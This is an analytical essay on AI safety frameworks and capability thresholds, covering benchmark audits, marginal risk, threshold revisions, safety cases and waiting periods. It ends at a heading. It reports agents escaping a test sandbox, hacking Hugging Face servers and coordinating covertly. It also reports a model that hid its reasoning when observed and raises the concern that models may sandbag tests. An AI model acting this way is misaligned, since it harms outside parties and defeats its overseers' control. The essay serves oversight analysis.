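SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard test of whether models could fix problems in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the test, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the whole set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems in training, and concluded that the test no longer measured coding ability.

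These faults lower some scores and raise others, so two models could be ranked in the wrong order. About 82 of the 138 problems had faulty checks, which is 16 percent of the roughly 500 problems in the set. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore lose up to 16 points. A weaker model that had memorized the published solutions might pass the same checks, because its answers would match what the checks require.

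The 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the rest of the set, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that models kept failing. This was an efficient way to find checks that reject right answers, but an auditor would have to examine the passes too to find checks that accept wrong ones.

### What makes scores more comparable

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several ways to compare models more accurately. Testers can use consistent prompts, exclude questions that models may have seen in training, and distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. But a fixed protocol like this may suit one model better than another and miss what each can do at its best. The ARC results suggest publishing one score under a common protocol for comparison and another with the best available elicitation for decisions about danger.

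Both scores need a stated budget of time, tokens and attempts. Stating the budget lets another developer repeat the test, though it doesn't make the result more accurate. It also helps show whether a failure might be due to an early stop, which is why METR checks whether its models had enough tokens. On Zero Energy, a tighter limit would have hidden many of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 are fairly direct evidence that adding tasks reduces the uncertainty that comes from having too few. The upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate with METR's old tasks and 2.3 times with the new, larger set. The intervals don't account for other sources of error, such as the choice of how to score cheating. METR's interval of five to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes one treatment of cheating and excludes the estimates of 71 and 270 hours that other treatments give.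 Testers who report a single interval should therefore also report how the result changes under other reasonable choices, as METR did here.

Outsiders can help find which choices matter. METR publishes its data, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could check its statistical assumptions without access to the models, but they could not check whether the models would get the same results again. An outside organisation has to run its own tests to check that, and its access to the models is often short. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release in September. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR also said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

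Better tests can be harder to score consistently. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is closer to real research than fixing a program that a computer can check, but the score now depends on the opinions of METR's staff, and another organisation could score the same work differently.

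## Whether a threshold keeps its meaning across settings and over time

Suppose Alder has a perfect test, and its latest model would score 27 out of 50 under any fair conditions. The danger the model poses still depends on who can use it, what other models those people could use instead, what protections are in place, and what Alder does with the model before releasing it. All of this can change while the score stays the same, and Alder can also rewrite the threshold.

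### The same model behind a filter and in the open

Alder could offer the model to 20 security companies whose staff it has checked, sell it to the public from its own servers, or publish the weights. It would know every user at the security companies. A public service might have millions of users, but Alder could filter their requests and close their accounts. If it published the weights, it would permanently lose this control.

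A model with published weights therefore needs a lower threshold for action. In the earlier example, better tools, further training and longer runs added 16 tasks to a model's score in the year after its release. Alder can retest a model on its own servers every few months and tighten the filters as the score rises, so a margin of ten tasks may be enough. It cannot do this with published weights, so the margin would have to cover all 16 tasks from the start. If the model becomes dangerous at 35 tasks, Alder would have to act at 19 instead of 25.

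OpenAI released Astra to the public with strict safeguards and at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyber attacks, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. The public version of Astra could therefore be less useful to a criminal than Sol, although a persistent attacker can keep trying and Astra's help is likely to be better. If someone stole the weights of both models, Astra would clearly be more dangerous.

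### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI uses a similar idea to decide which dangers to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria a danger must meet under the 2025 framework, including novelty.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Alder compares each model with the last one released by any company, and treats an increase of less than 20 percent in an attacker's chance of success as small. If five models in a row each raise that chance by 15 percent, every comparison shows a small increase, but the chance has roughly doubled (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01).

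Open-weight models are an especially important baseline because nobody can withdraw them or restore their filters. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that they lag the best closed models by about four months. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles an attacker's chance of success compared with the best open model, and that this chance is 1 percent with the best closed model today and doubles every eight months. If the best open model is always four months behind the best closed one, an attacker's chance with the closed model is always 2^(4/8), or about 1.4, times the chance with the open one. If the open model is always seven months behind, the ratio is 2^(7/8), or about 1.8. In both cases the law never applies, even though the attacker's chance with the best closed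 model rises to 8 percent in two years. If the law used a fixed baseline of 1 percent, it would apply after eight months.

The lag also limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026, so if AISI's range holds, an open model will match its cyber ability between January and April 2027. It could take longer, since the estimate comes from earlier models. A few months are still useful, because defenders can use Astra to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good.

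Despite the baseline problem, there is a good case for considering marginal risk. A safeguard has drawbacks, and if people can easily get the same help elsewhere, it may do little to reduce the danger. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The leading Western closed models refused to help reconstruct the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the agents. An attacker could also have used GLM 5.2, so the refusals hindered the defenders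 without keeping this kind of help from attackers.

The chipmaker Nvidia argued that the incident showed why defenders need open models. Amodei replied that in some areas open models might help attackers more than defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the matter. The incident only partly supports Nvidia's argument, because a closed model with special access for defenders might have worked as well. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access afterwards.

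Another argument is that a careful developer that holds back while others don't may lose its lead to less careful ones without making anyone safer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

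These conditions are useful, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. GovAI points out that an escape clause gives a company an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk is small even when it isn't. The promise to remain more protective also still allows a large reduction in safeguards if the comparison is with the careless rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95 percent of attackers and a rival's would stop 40 percent. OpenAI could lower its own to 50 percent and still be more protective, so the least careful developer would largely determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent this.

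### Danger before release: the Hugging Face incident

A rule that applies only at release assumes that a model does little harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test meant to measure how dangerous the models were.

The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that could get outside software packages only through a program called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and then looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack by itself. OpenAI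 linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

Two models were involved in the break-in. OpenAI was treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cyber, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, two days before the break-in. But most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used. The technical report describes this model as highly capable and about the same scale as Sol, without placing it at High or Critical. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the research model, so a safeguard required only before a release would never have applied to it.

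One can reasonably argue that the research model should have counted as Critical because it carried out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's technical report says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. But the agents also used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet, and they passed discoveries to each other on an improvised message board. The group may have achieved something that no single agent could have, and OpenAI's framework rates models individually.

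OpenAI had warnings. On 26 May, agents in training runs reached the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team noticed instances of forbidden access around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but they decided they did not need to stop it. Staff found a more serious break-in on 5 July, took Artifactory offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

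OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the research model during the test because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). By contrast, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and cyber tests had already given good reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. This points to a problem with using a test result to decide when to add protections. A developer needs strong protections to run a dangerous test safely, but may not know how strong they must be until it has the result. The developer can avoid this problem by assuming that a new model is at least as capable as the best one it has already tested.

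The incident also shows how much the danger from one model can vary with its setting. OpenAI had switched off the filters and other protections used in its products to measure the models' full ability. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, it found that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. A model that looked safe as a product could therefore be dangerous in its developer's laboratory. The choice of tasks also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

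A capability threshold does not measure this tendency. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with bait to tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra was the safer model in this test, although it was at a higher level under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model that recognised the bait might behave differently elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra would behave in other settings.

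OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covered some dangers before release, since both High and Critical require protections during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. The law may have a similar gap. Constantin reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the European Union's incident-reporting rules may not cover a model that its developer never released.

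After the incident, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and all tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, staff could let a run continue without ruling out a serious problem. Complying with the new rule takes about 20 percent of the computing power that goes into running the monitored models.

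The rule depends on what a model does as well as how capable it is, so it can catch some dangers that a capability threshold misses. OpenAI has since gone further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes separate research, internal and external stages, with a safety review before a model can advance to the next one. An internal model therefore has to pass a review before employees can use it for practical work, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

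### How developers have changed their thresholds

The table lists the main revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI that affect which dangers trigger a safeguard, or what the developer must then do.

| Date | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No release of a model above "medium" risk | Release possible even at Critical, with sufficient safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is among the tracked dangers | Persuasion is outside the framework |
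| February 2026 | Anthropic | Implied pledge to pause if risk cannot be kept acceptable | No general pledge to pause |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | A threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | Only the higher threshold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber under "active assessment" | No mention of cyber |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise of security against theft by states at a later level | Recommendation to the whole industry |
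| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of some internal work | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, from Sol's level up |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes itself as a "living document." When OpenAI replaced that version, Fortune (2025) reported the old "medium" limit and noted that experts disagreed about the changes. The old limit concerned the risk a model presented, whereas Critical describes a model's ability, so the release of Astra at Critical is less of a reversal than it seems. OpenAI maintains that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

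OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed out that the old Critical level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their interests.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was always conditional. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a race against a reckless developer close to causing a catastrophe. Version 2 had a broader exception, which applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic abandoned the general pledge in version 3.0, arguing that pausing alone would let less responsible developers take the lead, but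 it kept the protections it already had.

Anthropic's treatment of cyber is harder to assess. It had never set a formal cyber threshold, so version 3.0 did not remove one. But Anthropic gave no reason for dropping cyber, and two months later its Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. GovAI suggests Anthropic may have concluded that cyber attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, an explanation at the time would have let outsiders check that judgement against AISI's results.

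Removing the lower AI research threshold had a more definite effect. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Now it must do so only if the model also meets the much higher threshold for the pace of progress.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its planned 2026 framework revision by early December. The company said in August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, which the press called a rewrite. Its November post describes new procedures but is not a new version of the framework. A new version would not necessarily change OpenAI's obligations under California law, which the company meets with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. There is also some doubt about who maintains the thresholds.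 *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Learning from experience or moving the line

Developers had little experience when they wrote the first frameworks, so some of their thresholds were bound to be wrong. OpenAI clearly learned from the break-in, which exposed a danger that the old rules had not adequately covered. It made its monitoring stricter in response, and accepted a substantial burden to do so.

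Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is different, since competition does not make a model less dangerous. Anthropic had learned that it was unwilling to pause alone. GovAI first reacted negatively, but concluded that admitting this was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. It also reports Anthropic's argument that burdensome consequences had given the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Weaker consequences may therefore make a company more honest about crossings, but an honest declaration protects people only if effective action follows. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met the AI research threshold fits its argument, but one case can't show that the company would have stayed silent under the old rules.

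The timing of a threshold change helps show whether the developer was responding to new evidence or to convenience. Suppose Alder's experts discover that modern waterworks are harder to attack than they thought, and now estimate that the danger begins at 40 tasks instead of 35. Alder could reasonably raise its mark for action from 25 to 30. If it does so before testing a new model, the change is fairly credible. If the model has already scored 27 and Alder wants to release it next week, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the release prompted the change. Alder could show the effect of the change by publishing the evidence for the new estimate and reporting whether the model would have crossed the old mark. Anthropic could have done the same with Mythos 5 when it narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons.

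Another option is to agree in advance on what would justify changing a threshold. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The limits could be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before any model exceeded one. Shared limits would reduce the pressure on a careful company to loosen its rules when a rival did. But the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. It would also need a definition of sufficient confidence, or companies could again disagree about whether a limit was being raised because of the evidence or only because they wanted to release the next model.

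## How to act when a crossing cannot be settled

A developer sometimes has to act before it knows which side of a threshold its model is on. Suppose Alder has replaced its 50 waterworks tasks with longer attacks because the originals became too easy. Its new indicator is a 50 percent time horizon like METR's, measured only on attacks. Alder's experts think the danger begins at 32 hours. The estimate for Alder's newest model is 20 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8 to 50 hours, and Alder puts the chance that the model is over the threshold at about one in six. Alder could apply the safeguards anyway, rely on an earlier alert level, argue that the model is safe enough, or wait for a fixed time.

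### Applying the safeguards anyway

Under a precautionary rule, a developer applies the safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out a crossing. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for biology in 2025. Alder would do the same, because 32 hours is well inside its interval.

Whether safeguards are worthwhile in this case depends on their cost and on the chance that the model is over the threshold. Suppose they cost Alder and its customers $30 million a year, and prevent $240 million of damage a year if the model is over the threshold and nothing otherwise. At a one-in-six chance, the expected benefit is $40 million, so the safeguards are worth having. At a 5 percent chance, it is $12 million, which is less than they cost. The expected benefit equals the cost at 30 ÷ 240, or 12.5 percent. "Cannot rule out" sets no minimum probability, so a developer that took the words literally would apply the safeguards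 even at 1 percent. That may still be right for biological weapons, where the possible harm is so large that even a very small chance justifies a lot of expense.

The burden on the developer also depends on the safeguard. Holding back training is a heavier burden than adding a filter to a finished product, which is fairly light. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its protections. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

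Precautionary safeguards also tend to become permanent. Alder's next model will probably be more capable, so if Alder cannot rule out danger from this model, it will not be able to rule it out from the next. It could remove the safeguards only if it found a better test or learned that the danger begins well above 32 hours. Once the filters are running, Alder has little commercial reason to pay for that research.

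How much this precaution wastes depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the danger really begins at 500 hours. If ability doubles every four months, the safeguards will be unnecessary for about a year and a half, until Alder's models reach that level. If it doubles every two years, they will be unnecessary for more than nine years. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for precaution, at least for safeguards that Alder can sustain.

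### A margin sized by the speed of progress

Alder could avoid some of this doubt by acting at a level well below 32 hours. The right level depends on how quickly models improve and how long Alder takes to respond.

Suppose ability doubles every four months and a full round of tests takes two months. The estimate of 20 hours describes the model as it was when testing began. By the time Alder has the result, further training and better tools have raised the figure to 20 × 2^(2/4), or about 28 hours. It will reach 32 hours about three weeks later.

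An alert level must be low enough to allow for the whole delay between a missed warning and working safeguards. In the worst case, a model is just below the alert level when a round of tests begins, so Alder catches it only when the next round ends and must then build the safeguards. If Alder starts a round every three months, each round takes two months, and the safeguards take three months to build, the delay is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 months. Ability doubles twice in that time, so Alder must set the alert at 32 ÷ 4 = 8 hours.

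| New round of tests | Length of a round | Time to build safeguards | Total delay | Growth in ability | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 months | 2 months | None, already built | 4 months | 2-fold | 16 hours |
| Every 3 months | 2 months | 3 months | 8 months | 4-fold | 8 hours |
| Every 6 months | 2 months | None, already built | 8 months | 4-fold | 8 hours |
| Every 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | 8-fold | 4 hours |

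Alder's model is above all of these alert levels, so Alder should have started on the safeguards months ago, whether or not the model is over 32 hours. Based on the table, building safeguards early also seems to be a good substitute for frequent testing. With the safeguards ready, Alder can test every six months and keep the same alert level as a developer that tests every three months and starts building after the alarm.

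These levels assume that the tests are accurate. Alder's interval shows that the true figure could be 50 hours, 2.5 times the estimate. Reactor engineers leave room for errors in their instruments, and to do the same for an error of this size, Alder would have to lower an alert level of 8 hours to 3.2. Models would then set off the alarm more than a year before they became dangerous. That is acceptable if Alder only has to start building filters when the alarm goes off, but not if it has to stop training.

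Progress may also speed up. If ability starts to double every three months instead of every four, it will grow more than sixfold in eight months, and a model just under the 8-hour alert could reach about 50 hours before the safeguards are ready. A margin based on past progress is therefore least reliable when AI speeds up AI research.

Some existing rules set a fixed interval for reviews. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI has committed under EU rules to review its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. If ability doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold between reviews six months apart. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, which could shorten the gap considerably.

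To set a margin of any size, testers need some idea of how wrong they could be. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that they have one. They wrote this in a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They point out that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, though developers often treat it as an upper bound. They also think very capable models will probably be able to underperform on purpose. If so, the tests would be least trustworthy just after a large jump in ability, when Alder would need them most.

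### A standing argument in place of a fixed trigger

Alder could also argue that the model is safe enough in its present use, without settling whether it is over 32 hours. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Alder might argue that its filters stop nearly all beginners and that thieves are unlikely to get the weights. If the evidence is good, the argument holds whether the model's true figure is 20 hours or 40.

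Anthropic's Risk Reports take this approach. The company sets out its reasons for thinking the danger is low enough, and outsiders can challenge a particular step, as the September review did when it objected to how few biology experts Anthropic had consulted. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the reports because they often reveal things that embarrass the developers. But he doubts that a law could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game, and he asks who would decide whether a report is good enough.

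OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes applying the same idea during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

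Each stage that OpenAI described in November needs a different argument. During research, OpenAI has to show that it can contain the model. Before employees use it more widely, the focus shifts to alignment tests and close monitoring, and before release it shifts to misuse by large numbers of people. The research stage also has some very simple triggers. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A forbidden connection is much easier to observe than an ability to cause catastrophe, although a monitor could still miss it.

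Outsiders will check parts of OpenAI's argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
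- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- their reasoning would give them away if they did.

These claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi still thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

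A standing argument still depends on a threshold, because the word "acceptably" requires a limit on risk. Suppose Alder's reviewers agree on a one-in-six chance that the model is over 32 hours, and a one-in-five chance that the safeguards would fail if it were. The chance of both is one in 30, or about 3.3 percent. A reviewer who would accept no more than 1 percent rejects Alder's case, while one who would accept 5 percent approves it on the same evidence. OpenAI's word "frontier" also implies a threshold, since someone has to decide which training runs need a safety case.

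The hidden threshold at least applies to a more relevant quantity, because it accounts for the safeguards as well as the model's ability. But a company can relax an unwritten standard without anyone noticing. Alder could prevent this by stating in advance how much risk it will accept and which findings would defeat its argument. For example, it might promise to withdraw the model if testers got past the filters in more than 1% of attempts.

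### Acting by date

The simplest way to act under doubt is to wait for a fixed time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining (the first stage of training, on very large amounts of data) for its next frontier model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says the company moved it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

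Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before a new model helps to build others. This wait doesn't depend on any finding about the model's abilities, and outsiders with access to the company's records can easily check whether Anthropic has kept to it. But a wait has to be long enough for the work that must be done during it. Alder's tests take two months, so a 14-day wait would end more than six weeks before the results arrived. A 60-day wait would just about cover a round of tests, and a 90-day wait would leave Alder a month to respond to the results.

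Waiting also slows progress less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the forecast, a 60-day wait after each new frontier model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Their figures depend on one forecasting model, but their explanation is likely to hold as long as successive AI models are close in capability.

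A rule by date does not get rid of thresholds either. Anthropic has to decide what counts as a new frontier model, and a company could avoid the wait by calling a major improvement an update. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level". When the wait ends, Alder's model still has an estimate of 20 hours and an interval of 8 to 50. Alder is better off only if it has used the time to gather evidence or build safeguards.

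### The rules Amodei wants in law

On the same day, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Together, they cover most of what Alder might do.

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.

2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.

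3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.

4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.

5. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The fifth principle is an if-then commitment with the force of law, so a government would again have to decide whether a model had crossed a line. The other four would help, because the assessments, tests and evaluators would produce evidence and the wait would leave time to examine it. Amodei calls his proposal an early outline, and InfoCom gives no figure for the limits in the fifth principle. Whether a model like Alder's had crossed them would depend on where the law set them and how it treated a wide interval.

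Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Critics want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would also need a threshold, and evaluators would have to recognise that a model had crossed it before anyone lost control.

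### Binding and flexible commitments

The case for binding commitments is strongest when the evidence is unclear, because commercial pressure can then decide what a company does. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that even if every company agreed that a slowdown would be safer, none would want to go first, since it could lose customers, investors and researchers with each week of delay. It gives OpenAI's release of Astra as an example. Safety testers found that Astra could detect that it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it detected that someone was reading. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

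A voluntary promise can also weaken before anyone needs it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its level 4 in advance, including the tests that would give early warning of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025, it had defined general capability thresholds for level 4 but not the warning tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It had published a marked-up copy of the changes, but its main version history did not explicitly mention that the promise had been removed.

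The best case for flexibility comes from an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it in a personal capacity. The employee argues that a binding promise helps only if its author correctly foresees what will make people safer. The old policy got many teams at Anthropic to work together on filters that are hard to get around, which they might not have done otherwise. Its effect on security was mixed, because staff concentrated on a few measures to protect the weights and may have neglected more ordinary weaknesses.

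The next level would have been much harder to reach. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well need protection against state-backed attackers within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. If Anthropic had paused alone, without clear evidence of danger, governments might have dismissed the pause as a false alarm. The employee helped to write the policy and so has an interest in defending it, but also admits that Anthropic had let people think its promises were firmer than they were, and doubts that either version of the policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

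Collman and colleagues raise a problem for both sides. They reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the developer would accept after applying its safeguards, or included a plan to estimate the chance of missing a danger. Binding a company to such a framework would not protect anyone from a danger it left out. At Alder, the known danger leaves a risk of about 3.3 percent. If there is also a separate 5 percent chance of a serious danger that nobody there has thought of, the total is about 8 percent, and even the reviewer who would accept a 5 percent risk should reject the case.

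The 5 percent is a guess, and a company that wanted to proceed could guess 0.5 percent instead. Collman and colleagues accept that such numbers may be guesses but want developers to publish them so that others can criticise them. This seems right, though publishing them would improve decisions only if someone with authority over the company took the criticism seriously. Anthropic's move from fixed levels to written arguments partly meets their objection, since the company can express doubt in a written argument, but it doesn't meet their demand for a stated limit on risk.

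A reasonable compromise is for a developer to make binding commitments about what it can foresee. Alder cannot be sure that 32 hours is the right threshold, so it should be free to change that figure if it publishes its reasons. It can already promise to test every three months, to let outsiders see the evidence, and to keep safeguards on a model while its status is in doubt. It also needs a fixed rule for when reviewers cannot tell whether a model is safe, such as not releasing it more widely until they can. Alder would find that rule hard to keep whenever a rival was ahead, and would be more likely to keep it if the law required the same of the rival.

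## Training compute and perplexity as triggers

A developer can measure training compute and perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts text, without waiting for people to agree on what the model can do. Alder would know both numbers before it could finish a two-month round of attack tests. Both are therefore easy to observe, but it is unclear whether danger tracks either one closely enough to make it a good trigger.

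### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute at six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) per token of training text. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the estimate is

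6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula for training compute. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, according to the Brazilian news report *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (Exame, 2026). Using the total instead would overstate the model's training compute by a factor of 35.

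Outsiders can also estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Exame reports that Microsoft used 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days, or about 5.3 × 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, the total was 5.3 × 10^25 operations, and at twice that rate it was just over 10^26. The true rate depends on the number format and on how busy the software kept the chips, so this estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

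### What the legal figures set off

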